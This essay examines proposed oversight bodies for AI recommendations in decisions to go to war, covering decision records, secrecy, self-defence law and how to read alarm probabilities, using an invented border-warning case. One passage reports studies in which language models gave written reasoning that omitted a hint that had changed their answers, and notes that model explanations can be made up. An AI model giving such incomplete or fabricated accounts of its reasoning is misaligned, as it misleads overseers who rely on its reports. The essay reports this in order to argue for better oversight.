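# Oversight bodies for AI recommendations in military decisions: what they would do and how

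## How AI recommendations enter military decisions, and what an oversight body would add

Armed forces and governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to guide weapons and to help people make decisions. An AI decision-support system is software that gives human decision-makers analyses, predictions or recommendations but does not itself act. Such a system might pick out unusual troop movements in satellite images, forecast an adversary's next step or rank a government's possible responses. A person still makes the decision, but works from material that the software has already filtered and ordered, often in a way that nobody involved in the decision could reconstruct.

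An AI oversight body would be a standing institution that examines and advises on the use of AI in military decisions but does not make those decisions. Mitja Sienknecht, a researcher at the European University Viadrina in Germany, has proposed one for decisions about going to war. Her proposal came out of Anticipating the Future of War, a research project that ran from 2022 to 2025 with funding from the Australian Department of Defence. Toni Erskine of the Australian National University led the project and edited its two collections of articles with Steven E. Miller of Harvard University.

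*Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026), the introduction to the later collection, groups the difficulties under four "complications". Machines may displace human judgement, which matters for deterrence because each side assumes that human caution and fear guide the other. People may defer to computer outputs and lose their own expertise. Opaque software may leave a government unable to justify a war to its citizens or to other states. AI may also change the organisation by rerouting information and disrupting chains of command. Erskine and Miller place Sienknecht's proposal under the fourth complication, though it also bears on the other three.

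### Going to war, choosing targets and automated self-defence

A resort-to-force decision is a state's decision about whether and when to start a war or other use of armed force. A small group of political leaders usually makes it, advised by senior officers. The jus ad bellum, the international law on when a state may use force, applies to these decisions. It rests mainly on the United Nations Charter, which prohibits the use of force with exceptions such as self-defence.

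A targeting decision is a decision about whom or what to attack in an armed conflict. International humanitarian law, which governs how force may be used once a conflict exists, applies to these decisions. A model that recognises missile launchers in images can feed a warning in peacetime and a target list in war, but the warning is much harder to check. Armed forces make many targeting decisions, so they can in principle compare recommendations with results and work out an error rate. Wars begin rarely and in different ways, so a system that forecasts them has almost no track record to examine.

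Both uses leave a human to decide, but in automated self-defence the system works out a response and carries it out itself. Erskine and Miller mention automated replies to cyber attacks and encounters between autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, wrote a scenario for the project. In it, an encounter between underwater vehicles escalates into war, partly because one system cannot interpret a warning shot as a signal. An oversight body that comments on recommendations would have none to comment on at that moment, so it could only examine the system's rules beforehand and the record afterwards.

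### From the sensor to the minister

Suppose a government runs a system that watches its border with a hostile neighbour. The system displays a warning that the neighbour will attack within 72 hours, with the figure "95%" next to it. The government must decide whether to mobilise, strike first or wait. This case is invented, but the steps between the sensors and the cabinet are ordinary, and AI can shape the decision at each of them.

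Satellites, intercepted communications and social media produce far more material than people can read, so software selects what deserves attention. In a brief for Erskine's policy report *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Sarah Logan of the Australian National University points out that intelligence agencies depend on commercial firms for much of the data behind large language models (AI that produces text). The agencies cannot easily check what they buy. Online text is also mostly in English, so if the border system used such a model, it might handle the neighbour's debates badly. Deeks adds that another state may have deliberately corrupted the data.

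Next, the model's developers choose the past cases it learns from and the threshold at which it raises an alarm. Integrators, who work between the developers and the users, then fit the system into an organisation. Maurice Chiodo, Dennis Müller and Sienknecht, who wrote about this group for the project, say that others often overlook that integrators exist. In the border case, integrators might decide whether the display shows one forecast or several, who receives it, and whether a percentage appears.

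An analyst then compares the warning with other intelligence and writes an assessment. The analyst may change "95%" to "almost certain", and the reader may no longer be able to tell that the judgement came from software. Staff officers turn the assessment into options. Karina Vold, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, sees a benefit in using AI at this stage, since it can limit and prioritise the courses of action that tired people under pressure have to consider. But the commander then cannot consider the options that the AI leaves out.

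The legal adviser asks whether the threat would justify self-defence, and whether force would be necessary and proportionate. The answers depend on facts that have come through all the earlier steps. Finally, the minister or commander reads one or more short briefs. Erskine and Miller note that the United States alone has 18 intelligence organisations, which may well run separate AI systems and send competing assessments upwards. Agreement between them could also mislead, because two agencies that rely on the same supplier's model may appear to have reached the same conclusion independently.

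*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* uses the term "distributed agency" for this spread of influence across people, places and networked systems. The term is a useful reminder that having a human at the end of the chain does not keep the decision human. By the time the warning reaches the minister, other people and programs have settled most of its contents.

### How much of this already happens

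Targeting is the military use of AI recommendations with the fullest public record. The US Department of Defense set up Project Maven in April 2017 to speed up its use of big data and machine learning, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025). Erskine and Miller refer to systems Israel has used to recommend targets in Gaza. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, published by the European think tank cep in April 2026, describes AI in military workflows in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran and argues that AI-enabled targeting is failing. Even so, most of what outsiders know comes from journalists and researchers. In June 2026, Human Rights Watch was still calling for "immediate transparency" about the role of AI in militaries' use of force, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*.

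Much less is documented about AI's role in decisions to go to war. According to Erskine and Miller, AI already contributes indirectly, through the collection and analysis of intelligence. They also cite reports that the consultancy Rhombus Power and contractors working with US special forces have tested machine-learning systems for anticipating attacks. Those tests are fairly close to the border warning. Erskine and Miller call more direct contributions "imminent and inevitable" but later in the article concede that their forecast "remains speculative", which seems the fairer description on the public evidence. Governments deliberate about war in secret, however, so the lack of a documented case is weak evidence either way.

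US defence planners and analysts now have access to capable general-purpose AI models. In late 2024, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each made agreements that brought their models into US defence and national-security work through partner companies. A year later, the US Department of War announced that its new platform, GenAI.mil, would host Google's Gemini for Government. These arrangements do not establish that any government has consulted a model about starting a war.

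Erskine and Miller offer scenarios of automated self-defence rather than actual cases, and governments have renounced it fairly firmly in the nuclear field. France, the United Kingdom and the United States pledged in 2022 to keep human control over nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle in November 2024. These pledges require a human to give the order but don't specify how much of the advice behind it can come from AI.

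Diplomats have paid little attention to the use of AI in decisions to start a war. The declaration on military AI that 51 states signed in 2023 focuses on weapons and international humanitarian law. A non-binding document that 61 states supported in Seoul in 2024 goes somewhat further by mentioning the UN Charter and the risk that AI lowers the threshold of conflict. Erskine and Miller call this use of AI a regulatory "blind spot", and one reason they give is that the software does not look like a weapon.

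### Why a human decision-maker may not be enough

Opacity is the difficulty of finding out how a machine-learning system reached an output. The system's rules come from training, which adjusts a great many numbers until the outputs fit past data, and people cannot read those numbers as reasons. Erskine and the sociologist Jenny L. Davis observe in Erskine's report that an organisation can record an output and refer to it later, yet still be unable to audit particular steps that led to it. The government in the border case could prove that its screen showed "95%" at a given minute but might be unable to explain why.

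Opacity matters more because people often don't treat the output with suspicion. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without adequate checking, and Erskine and Davis think that organisations can build it into their procedures, for example by allowing less time for checks. People also sometimes ignore good algorithmic advice, so a general instruction to distrust the machine would not solve the problem. In her own brief, Erskine warns of "unwarranted certainty" in judgements about the legality and justice of war. She wants leaders to learn that the outputs are guesses from data.

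For example, the "95%" on the screen might mean that 95 out of 100 past warnings with this score proved right. It might be a raw score with no such meaning. Or it might describe how well the system detects real preparations for an attack, which is different from the chance that an attack is coming.

Suppose the system flags 95% of the 72-hour periods that end in an attack and wrongly flags 5% of the quiet ones, and that an attack comes in 1 period out of 1,000. In 100,000 periods, the system would catch 95 of the 100 attacks and raise 4,995 false alarms in the 99,900 quiet periods. Fewer than 2% of its 5,090 warnings would be correct. If the two countries were already in a crisis and the chance of attack before the warning was 1 in 10, the same system's warning would be right about 68% of the time. These numbers are invented, like the border, but a minister who does not know which meaning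 applies, or how likely an attack was before the warning, cannot tell whether an attack is unlikely or probable.

A confidence score can also make a grave decision feel less serious. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, describes confidence scores and procedural checks as possible "moral insulation" for leaders, who may come to see violence as technically authorised rather than as their own act.

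If the war turns out to have been a mistake, it may be hard to say whose it was. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that no one person seems responsible. Developers, integrators, analysts, lawyers and ministers all had a part in the border decision, and each can blame the others. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposedly new responsibility problems of AI reduce to this old one, or to the question of whether groups can be responsible. If that is right, the remedy is mainly to change how institutions divide up their work, and making the software easier to explain would help only partly.

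### Two degrees of oversight

First-degree oversight of an AI system is oversight by someone who can change the individual decision, such as the minister or an analyst who can discard the warning. Second-degree oversight is oversight of the system, or of the people who exercise first-degree oversight, by someone who cannot change the individual decision, such as an auditor who reads the system's logs.

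*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for a person to oversee a system effectively. The overseer needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. In the border case, the minister clearly has the power but does not know how the system performs, what "95%" refers to, or which data went in. Specialists could supply that knowledge but do not sit in cabinet, and this gap is much of the case for an oversight body.

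Some second-degree oversight already exists. Logan mentions that Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security has reported on how the intelligence agencies use AI, and that many agencies have been setting up AI governance boards. But an inspector of intelligence agencies does not follow a recommendation through the defence staff and the lawyers to the cabinet, and a board inside one agency follows even less of that path.

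### Sienknecht's proposal

In *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, Sienknecht addresses the responsibility gap, which arises when a machine helps shape a harmful outcome and no human can fairly be held responsible for it. She proposes proxy responsibility, in which a person takes responsibility for the output of a machine or other agent that cannot bear responsibility itself. She argues that an AI oversight body would create the conditions for individuals to do this.

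Her brief in Erskine's report describes a body that would advise the groups involved in a decision on the resort to force. Its members would come from civil society, law, ethics and technology, and would also include integrators, developers and decision-makers. She would place it where the political, military, legal and economic systems meet. It would be a horizontally linked department within the military, with strong connections to the other three systems. She also wants it to serve as "a mechanism for democratic oversight".

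The mixed membership would bring together people who know the system and people who know the law and the politics, but developers and decision-makers would then help to examine their own work. A place inside the military would give the body access to information but fits poorly with democratic control. People disagree about whether advice would be enough or the body would need binding powers.

The DKI APCSS argument about insulation points to another danger. If a minister can say that experts had looked at the recommendation, the body becomes another procedural layer between the leader and the decision, and would widen the gap that Sienknecht wants it to close. To avoid this, its advice would have to leave the minister with more to decide and justify, for instance by setting out what relevant information the system cannot have.

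Sienknecht's brief says more about the body's composition and position than about its daily work. The weak points in the chain suggest five functions:

- It would make AI's part in a decision visible, so that a minister who reads the border warning can tell which statements came from software.
- It would check recommendations against international law and against the authority that a constitution gives to parliament and cabinet.
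- It would advise on how AI ties institutions together, for example when a ministry comes to rely on one company's model for its picture of a neighbouring state.
- It would help to settle, before a crisis, which person answers for acting on a system's output.
- It would monitor the systems in use and the expertise of the people who use them, since analysts who seldom work without the software may lose the ability to notice its errors.

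## Making the use of AI visible in the decision record

The record of a decision to use force could show that somebody used AI, what the AI contributed, and how it reached its output. An organisation can record use and contribution through ordinary, disciplined record-keeping, because both concern things that people did. Somebody installed the software, connected it to certain sources, read a result and put some version of it into a brief. How the system reached that result depends on what happened inside a trained model, and nobody can yet write that down in a form that a minister or a judge could reliably follow.

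People use "transparency" to mean recording that an AI system was used, recording what it contributed, and explaining how it worked, which causes confusion. In the border case, recording use means that the minister's brief identifies the warning as the output of a forecasting system. Recording contribution means that the brief attributes the 72-hour deadline to the system alone, while noting that other intelligence also points to troop movements. Explaining how the system worked would mean showing why these particular images and intercepts triggered the warning. The minister needs that explanation less than the other two facts, because a minister who knows that the deadline came only from the system can at least ask for a second source before acting on it.

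Sienknecht blames the responsibility gap on both opacity and the problem of many hands. Records of use and contribution help with the latter because they establish who did what, but they do little about opacity.

### Why a model's own explanation will not do

Many AI models can write out reasons for their answers, but an agency needs more than those reasons in its file. A large language model produces text by predicting which symbol is likely to come next, and Erskine and Miller stress that it does this whether or not the result is true. When an analyst asks the model why it gave a warning, it produces the reply in the same way.

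Ashley Deeks made a similar point in Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja's *The Double Black Box* (2025), a podcast interview about her book on national security AI. She said that a system's explanation may make intuitive sense and still be made up, and that it is very hard to tell whether the explanation gives the real basis for a recommendation.

Some models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps can influence the answer, so they are more useful than an explanation added afterwards, but they can also leave out what mattered. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but a reader who has only the text still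 cannot tell whether the account is complete. The border system, for example, might cite troop movements when a burst of social-media posts had set off the alarm.

Alan Rozenshtein, who interviewed Deeks, objected that people also rationalise, sometimes without knowing it. Deeks replied that Congress can call in the treasury secretary and keep asking questions until the answers make sense, which might be harder with a machine. That is true of conversation, but investigators can also test software by changing its inputs. If the agency has kept a copy of the system and its inputs, a technician can remove the social-media feed, run the system again and see whether it still raises the alarm. This test shows what the output depended on, though not how the model worked, and is a better use of an investigator's time than asking the model to explain its output.

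Better tools for explaining models might eventually narrow the gap. Deeks, who notes that she is not a computer scientist, says her understanding is that making a system easier to explain tends to make it less effective. If she is right, armed forces will sometimes choose a less explainable system because it is more effective. The file should therefore keep any explanation the model wrote, but record it as one of the model's outputs, not as evidence of how the model worked.

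### Inventory, label and log

An oversight body would first need an inventory of the AI systems that can feed into a decision on the use of force. Each entry would name the system's supplier, purpose, data sources and known limits, and the people who integrated it into the organisation. The inventory would also have to cover AI inside other products, since a mapping tool or translation package may contain a model that nobody thinks of as AI. Without the inventory, the body would have no way to notice that a system was missing from a decision file.

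Agencies can fill in the entries only if their suppliers cooperate. In her brief for Erskine's report, Deeks recommends contract terms that give the defence department a clear view of a system's data sets, training process and limitations. Agencies need to secure these terms before signing, while the supplier still wants the contract.

The inventory describes systems, so a label is needed to connect them to particular claims. The label is a mark that stays with an AI-derived statement as people summarise it for their superiors. Labelling whole documents would achieve little, because an assessment may mix human reporting, software translations and a machine forecast on one page. Classified documents in the United States already carry a secrecy mark on each paragraph, and a writer who reuses the material has to carry the mark over. An AI label could work the same way, staying with the statement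 even when the analyst changes "95%" to "almost certain".

A workable rule is to label a sentence only if the analyst would have no grounds to write it without the AI output. If analysts labelled everything that software had touched, nearly every sentence would carry a label and readers would stop noticing them. Under this rule, a forecast needs a label, as does a machine translation of the only intercept that mentions an attack, but a spelling correction does not. Labels can't show what a filter has discarded, such as the one report that pointed to peace, so someone has to check a sample of the discarded material from time to time.

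The log is the detailed record behind the label. It would contain:

- the version of the system and its settings, including the threshold for an alarm
- the inputs, with the time at which each source stopped
- the output, and any alternatives that the system ranked lower
- every change that a person made to the output, with a name and a time

The version matters because suppliers update their models, and a later test on a different version may give a different result. The alternatives matter because a display that shows only the leading forecast makes it look more certain than it was. As for human changes, Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams of the Australian National University recommend, in their brief for Erskine, that organisations identify and document the roles and responsibilities of systems and people. They note that organisations often misunderstand or exaggerate what AI tools can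 do when deciding which tasks to leave to people.

The log should also cover warnings that an analyst dismissed. If it records only the warnings that reached the minister, nobody can work out how often the system is wrong. The oversight body should receive its copy of the log as events happen, because officials can much more easily sanitize a file they assemble after a failed war.

### The border warning as a record

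A completed record for the border case might look like this, with invented entries. The figures assume that the "95%" on the display refers to the system's ability to detect past attacks, one of its possible meanings.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim in the minister's brief | "An attack within 72 hours is almost certain" |
| What AI did | Selected the images that the analyst saw; forecast the attack and its timing |
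| System | Border forecasting system, version 4.2, in service for three weeks |
| Output | Alarm at 06:10, with "95%" on the display |
| Meaning of "95%" | The system flagged 95% of past 72-hour periods that ended in an attack, and 5% of the quiet ones. The figure is not the chance of an attack |
| Inputs | Satellite images to 05:40, intercepts to 04:00, social-media posts to 06:00. No diplomatic reporting |
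| Lower-ranked alternative | A large military exercise. The integrators had set the display to show one forecast only |
| Human changes | 07:15, analyst replaced "95%" with "almost certain". 07:50, staff officer cut the sentence about missing diplomatic reporting |
| Support from other sources | Troop movements: two sources. The 72-hour deadline: none |
| Test run at 08:30 | No alarm without the social-media posts |
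| Chance of attack given the alarm | About 68% if it was 1 in 10 beforehand; under 2% if it was 1 in 1,000 |

None of these entries explains how the model works, but they would change how a minister saw the warning. Neither estimate supports "almost certain." The deadline depends on one program, and the alarm depends on a kind of source that an adversary could flood with false posts. Even 68% is alarming, but the minister would have good reasons to ask the embassy what it knows before ordering a strike.

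A busy minister would not read the whole table, so the brief itself might say, "This is an AI forecast, and no other source supports the deadline. The alarm depends on social-media posts that we have not verified." Whoever chooses those sentences has some of the power that the analyst had over "almost certain". This is a reason to let the minister open the full record and to let the oversight body compare it with the brief.

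The test run took more than two hours to appear, which is tolerable with a 72-hour warning. With ten minutes' warning, the record could contain only what the system logs automatically and what people had entered in advance.

### Secrecy around an opaque system

A good log helps only the people who can read it. Deeks uses the term "double black box" for opaque AI systems used within the secrecy of national security work. That secrecy keeps information from adversaries and therefore from the public too. It also keeps information from some of the people who do the work. Deeks told Rozenshtein and colleagues that a Justice Department lawyer cleared for a case about nuclear secrets would not be cleared for a counter-terrorism operation elsewhere.

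National security secrecy and the opacity of AI each make the other harder to overcome. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book, describes how legislators may not know whether intelligence officials used AI to produce a key report, and so may not know which incidents to investigate. If they don't know that AI was used, they never get to the harder questions about how it worked.

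Deeks thinks outsiders can put some indirect pressure on the "inner box", the opaque AI system itself. If a congressional committee always asks what explanation a system gave for its recommendation, officials will want systems that produce explanations. Congress can also withhold money until a system reaches a certain level of accuracy. The second method looks sounder to me because explanations can be made up, and a committee that rewards them may get ones that are fluent but untrue. The committee would do better to ask for error rates and the results of test runs.

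Tiered disclosure can release some of this information without publishing all of it. Caution is justified because an adversary could learn from a log which sources feed the system and what triggers its alarm. Decision-makers would receive the label and the short record before they decide. Overseers with security clearance would receive the full log at the same time, under the oversight body's terms of access. A parliamentary committee meeting in private would learn that AI had contributed to a decision on the use of force, what role it played, its known error rate and what humans changed. The public would get a summary of the inventory, the general rules and, after a review for secrets, the decision record.

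Patel doubts that AI fits easily into the existing American duties to notify Congress, because those duties apply to separate, identifiable actions such as a covert operation, while an AI system may run in the background all day. This is less of a problem for a decision to go to war, which is itself an identifiable event that can trigger the duty to disclose. Patel also asks whether legislators would need the raw outputs, case studies or simulations, and whether they have the expertise to judge them. The question about expertise is one of the better arguments for having specialists read the log first.

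Patel expects agencies to prefer secrecy to public disclosure and warns that general public statements may be boilerplate. But she cites a useful precedent, Congress's requirement that the government review for release important opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises intelligence surveillance. The published versions have gaps, but they have let outsiders see how some secret programmes operate and whether agencies followed the rules. Deeks's brief for Erskine adds a commitment to openness about reviews of AI errors in the field, with reviews of civilian casualties as a possible model.

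### What the rules require in 2026

The United States already publishes an inventory of federal AI uses, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies were exempt from the 2025 round. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, set the rules in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). By 22 December 2025, the agencies covered had to list their AI uses at every stage from pre-deployment to retirement, including AI inside other software and AI from outside suppliers. Even these agencies do not have to report their national security uses, according to Government Executive (2026), so an American version of the border system would probably not appear on any public list, whichever department ran it.

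The published inventory for 2025 contains about 3,600 uses of AI. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reports growth of nearly 70% over the previous year, while Government Executive reports 105%. Agencies have also been unsure what belongs on the list, and FedScoop attributes some of the changes between years to better reporting alone. If civilian agencies have this much trouble counting, a classified inventory would need clear definitions and someone to check it.

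A separate rule, President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, used to cover classified AI. It required agencies to make yearly inventories of national security AI with a "high impact" on rights and safety. Patel notes that it did not provide for publishing these inventories, but suggests that agencies could release unclassified summaries. The memorandum also required AI oversight staff to report each year to the heads of their agencies, with public versions as far as practicable.

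President Trump replaced that memorandum with NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. NSPM-11 also rescinds the guidance associated with the old memorandum, according to ExecutiveGov. It gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days to issue a policy on AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements, according to MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies*. That deadline was 3 September. Whether the old inventory duty has a successor depends on the new policy's terms, so it would be unsafe to treat the 2024 requirement as current law.

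The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to speed up adoption while preserving clear lines of accountability. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the American privacy group EPIC, accuses it of "lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum also directs agencies to revise their procurement so that they can quickly bring in advanced models from several suppliers, a smaller provision that may matter as much for the decision record. Agencies could use one supplier's model to check another's. But if they change models quickly, they will have more versions to keep track of, and an investigator may find that the model that produced a warning is no longer available.

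The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, but it similarly exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In any case, a government would need the label and the log to establish whether a particular warning came from an AI system, because an inventory of systems would not show this.

### Reconstructing a decision when the record has gaps

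Britain's inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which Sir John Chilcot chaired from 2009 until it reported in 2016, shows what investigators can do with documents. Its members read intelligence assessments, minutes of meetings and Tony Blair's notes to George W. Bush, and questioned the people involved. They could therefore compare what the intelligence supported with what ministers had told the public, and they concluded that the government had presented the threat from Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty.

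The inquiry could not establish the specific grounds for Blair's view that Iraq was in further breach of its obligations, although he had confirmed that view to the Attorney General's office and it was essential to the legal case for war. Human decisions can be opaque too, even when there is a large archive and a living witness.

With AI, such a gap could arise earlier. Suppose the archive in the border case contained an assessment that read "almost certain", and a minister's speech that used the same words. An investigator would find that the minister had repeated the intelligence faithfully. The exaggeration would have happened when the analyst translated "95%" into those words, and without the log the investigator would have nothing to compare the assessment with.

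Sarah Logan argues, in Erskine and Miller's summary, that democracies hold leaders to account for unjust wars through the documents officials produce while they deliberate, and that AI replaces some of that documented process with uncertainty. Her response is that institutions can assign accountability without absolute certainty or the usual bureaucratic records, and she does not demand that the model become transparent. She drew on the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia to make this argument in a seminar that the ANU Coral Bell School (2026) announced for March.

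The tribunal, which the United Nations ran from 1993 to 2017, had to judge killings whose organisers had little reason to leave written evidence. Its judges also had to rely on DNA analysis and satellite images, which they could not assess themselves. Logan takes three practices from their work: corroboration, contestability and authentication.

Corroboration means checking one kind of evidence against another. In the case against Radislav Krstić, survivors described mass executions. Shell casings and tissue residues from the execution sites, the contents of mass graves and aerial photographs supported their accounts. The border warning could similarly be checked against intelligence that did not pass through the same system or come from the same supplier's data.

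Contestability means that someone has a real chance to attack the evidence. In the Popović case, the defence called its own experts to challenge the prosecution's DNA matching, including the methods and the credentials of the people who did it. The judges decided the challenge had only strengthened the DNA evidence. A government could ask a second team, perhaps with a competing system, to argue that the neighbour was holding an exercise.

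Authentication concerns where evidence comes from and what has happened to it since. In the Tolimir case, the prosecution used American satellite images, but the United States did not allow anyone to discuss in court how it had made them. The defence objected, but the judges admitted the images, largely because they trusted the source. For AI, authentication would mean tracing the training data from its origin and recording where people or software had altered it.

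These practices reduce the need to know how a model works, but not the need to record AI's use and contribution. Judges who could not have run a DNA laboratory still reached reasoned verdicts, and a minister can ask for a second source without understanding neural networks. But an analyst can corroborate an AI warning with independent intelligence only if they know which reports came from the same system. The defence in Popović could attack the DNA evidence because it knew that the prosecution was relying on it. Tracing the origin of data also requires a record very similar to the log.

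The satellite images are a less comfortable precedent because the judges accepted a secret method on the strength of its source, so the defence could not properly contest it. An oversight body that accepted a warning from its own country's intelligence agency on the same basis would reproduce the outer black box. It would also come close to automation bias, since it would be trusting an institution as well as a machine. A supplier could similarly block questions by citing trade secrets, which is another reason to write access into the contract.

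A tribunal also has the advantage of judging events that have already happened. The graves existed whether or not anyone had kept records. But if the government in the border case strikes first and no attack comes, the strike may have prevented one, or the neighbour may never have planned one. Investigators might learn which if they one day gained access to the neighbour's archives. Until then, the best evidence of whether the decision was reasonable is what the minister and the analysts knew that morning, and only a record made at the time can preserve that reliably.

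Criminal courts give the accused the benefit of the doubt, which is right when someone may go to prison. But if an oversight body did the same, officials would benefit from keeping no log. The body would need to treat a missing log as a failure in itself, for which a named person must answer.

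## Checking recommendations against law and democratic authority

A good record would show the minister in the border case that the 72-hour deadline came from a forecasting system. The minister would still need to know whether the warning could justify a strike, and whether the government may order one without asking parliament. Legal advisers already deal with both questions, but few can judge how much a machine's output proves. An oversight body could supply that judgement and check that the legal advice takes account of it.

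In her brief for Erskine, Sienknecht wants such a body to give "ethical guidance" on the resort to force. To put this into practice, its members could ask five questions about each recommendation, in this order:

1. What exactly does it claim?
2. What evidence supports the claim, and how strongly?
3. Which legal test does the claim bear on?
4. What does that test require that the system cannot assess?
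5. Who has the authority to decide?

If officials in a hurry started with the legal test, they would argue about whether an attack in 72 hours is imminent before anyone had established how likely the attack was.

### How likely an attack is after an alarm

A recommendation can contain several claims. *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini, 2026) distinguishes between descriptive software, which organises data; predictive software, which estimates the chance of future events; and prescriptive software, which also recommends an action. The border warning is a prediction. A recommendation to "strike the missile bases tonight" would combine that prediction with claims that the strike would prevent the attack and that no milder measure would. Each claim needs its own evidence, because the system may have learned a great deal about troop movements but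 nothing about diplomacy.

Suppose the supplier has improved the border system. It still flags 95% of the 72-hour periods that end in an attack, but it now wrongly flags only 2% of the quiet ones, down from 5%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the chance that an alarm is right:

P(attack | alarm) = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate, and p, the prior, is the chance of an attack in that period before anyone saw the alarm. The formula divides the correct alarms by all the alarms. If an attack comes in 1 period out of 1,000, the result is:

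(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.045, or about 4.5%

In a crisis with a prior of 1 in 10, it is:

(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9) ≈ 0.84, or about 84%

The supplier has cut false alarms by 60%, but in quiet times more than 95% of warnings are still false. A government that struck first on every warning would attack its neighbour without cause about 21 times for each real attack it prevented.

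The two results again differ because they use different priors. Diplomats and analysts have to estimate the prior, and they may well disagree. The oversight body cannot settle that disagreement, but it can show the minister how much the result depends on it. With this system, the prior must be above about 2% for an alarm to make an attack more likely than not. The cabinet should therefore spend its time on whether relations were already bad enough to justify a prior that high.

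Analysts can also count the same evidence twice. If they had raised the prior to 1 in 10 because of the social-media posts that later set off the alarm, 84% would be too high. In quiet times, alarms from two equally good systems would raise the chance of attack from 1 in 1,000 to about 69%, but only if the systems did not share a supplier's data or some other source of error.

Real systems rarely come with all these numbers. Raven Sentry, a model that US special forces and contractors tried in Afghanistan between 2019 and 2021, reportedly predicted insurgent attacks with 70% accuracy. Without the false-alarm rate, nobody can use that figure to calculate the chance that a particular warning was right. Wars between states are much rarer than insurgent attacks, so developers would have to estimate the 95% and 2% from a few old conflicts or from simulations. The body should therefore ask how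 far off those estimates could be.

### When a forecast attack permits force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against each other. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice limited "armed attack" to force that is serious in scale and effects, so a minor border incident would not qualify. Roscini notes that the United States does not accept that a use of force can fall short of an armed attack.

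The government in the border case wants to know whether it may act before the neighbour does. Several scholars accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but whether the law allows even this is disputed. Roscini finds no legal basis for striking to prevent an attack that is merely possible. If anticipatory self-defence is lawful, he argues, imminence must mean that the attack is unavoidable and so close that there is no time to try anything else. The classic formula comes from Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, in an 1841 letter to Britain about a British raid on the steamboat *Caroline*. He demanded a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

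A 4.5% chance of attack falls far short of this. Even an 84% chance would not establish that the threat was imminent, because the law sets no percentage for imminence, which also depends on how soon the attack would come. In 72 hours the government could telephone the neighbour's leaders, go to the Security Council or move its aircraft out of range, so a strike that morning could be unlawful even if the alarm were right. With a ten-minute warning, the government would have no time to try these alternatives, but it would also have no time to check the alarm.

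Better forecasting could make this harder by giving governments confident warnings long before an attack. Rhombus Power says its models predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine four months ahead. On Roscini's reading, a forecast that early would not have entitled Ukraine to strike first, even though it was correct, but it would have been a good reason to prepare defences and seek a diplomatic solution.

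Necessity means that no reasonable alternative to force would protect the state. The government must have good grounds to expect peaceful measures to fail, but it doesn't have to try them all first. It should normally demand that the attacker stop, unless that would be futile. The right to use force in self-defence is suspended once the Security Council takes measures that effectively restore peace.

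Proportionality limits how a state may respond to an attack. Some lawyers compare the scale of the response with that of the attack. Roscini prefers the more widely held view, which compares the response with what the state needs to do to stop the attack, because the first test might make a state give up its only effective defence. Scale still matters as evidence of the state's purpose. In 2003 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had acted disproportionately when it destroyed two Iranian frigates and other vessels after a mine damaged one US warship without killing anyone. In 2005 the court rejected Uganda's claim that cross-border raids justified taking Congolese towns and airports hundreds of kilometres from the border.

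AI could contribute to each test, and Roscini gives many possible uses. The table sets some of them beside the decisions that would remain.

| Legal test | What AI might contribute | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent attack | Signs of preparation; an estimate of the chance and timing | Whether the evidence is good enough, and whether there is really no time for alternatives |
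| Necessity | Comparisons with past crises; simulated reactions to talks or sanctions | Whether an alternative is reasonable |
| Proportionality | Estimates of blast damage, civilian deaths and harm to the environment | What repelling the attack requires, and how much harm that justifies |

Roscini also suggests that AI could estimate whether an aggressor will strike again, much as American courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. But court software can draw on data about thousands of defendants, and there are far fewer aggressor states.

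### What the system cannot assess

The tests depend on words such as "reasonable" and "excessive". In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (2018), Deeks, Lubell and Murray raise a concern about turning "contested and malleable concepts" into binary decision trees. Roscini takes up this concern and argues, relying partly on a 2019 Red Cross report, that software can detect objects but cannot reason about abstract ideas. His argument is less convincing now that language models can write fluent legal arguments about necessity. But a fluent argument doesn't settle how much harm to accept for the sake of defence, and in a democracy officials are expected to make that choice and justify it.

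Roscini notes in a footnote that a proportionality test comparing the scale of the attack and the response would be easier to code than one comparing the response with its purpose. Programmers may therefore build the test they can measure, although most scholars reject it. The oversight body should find out which test a system uses.

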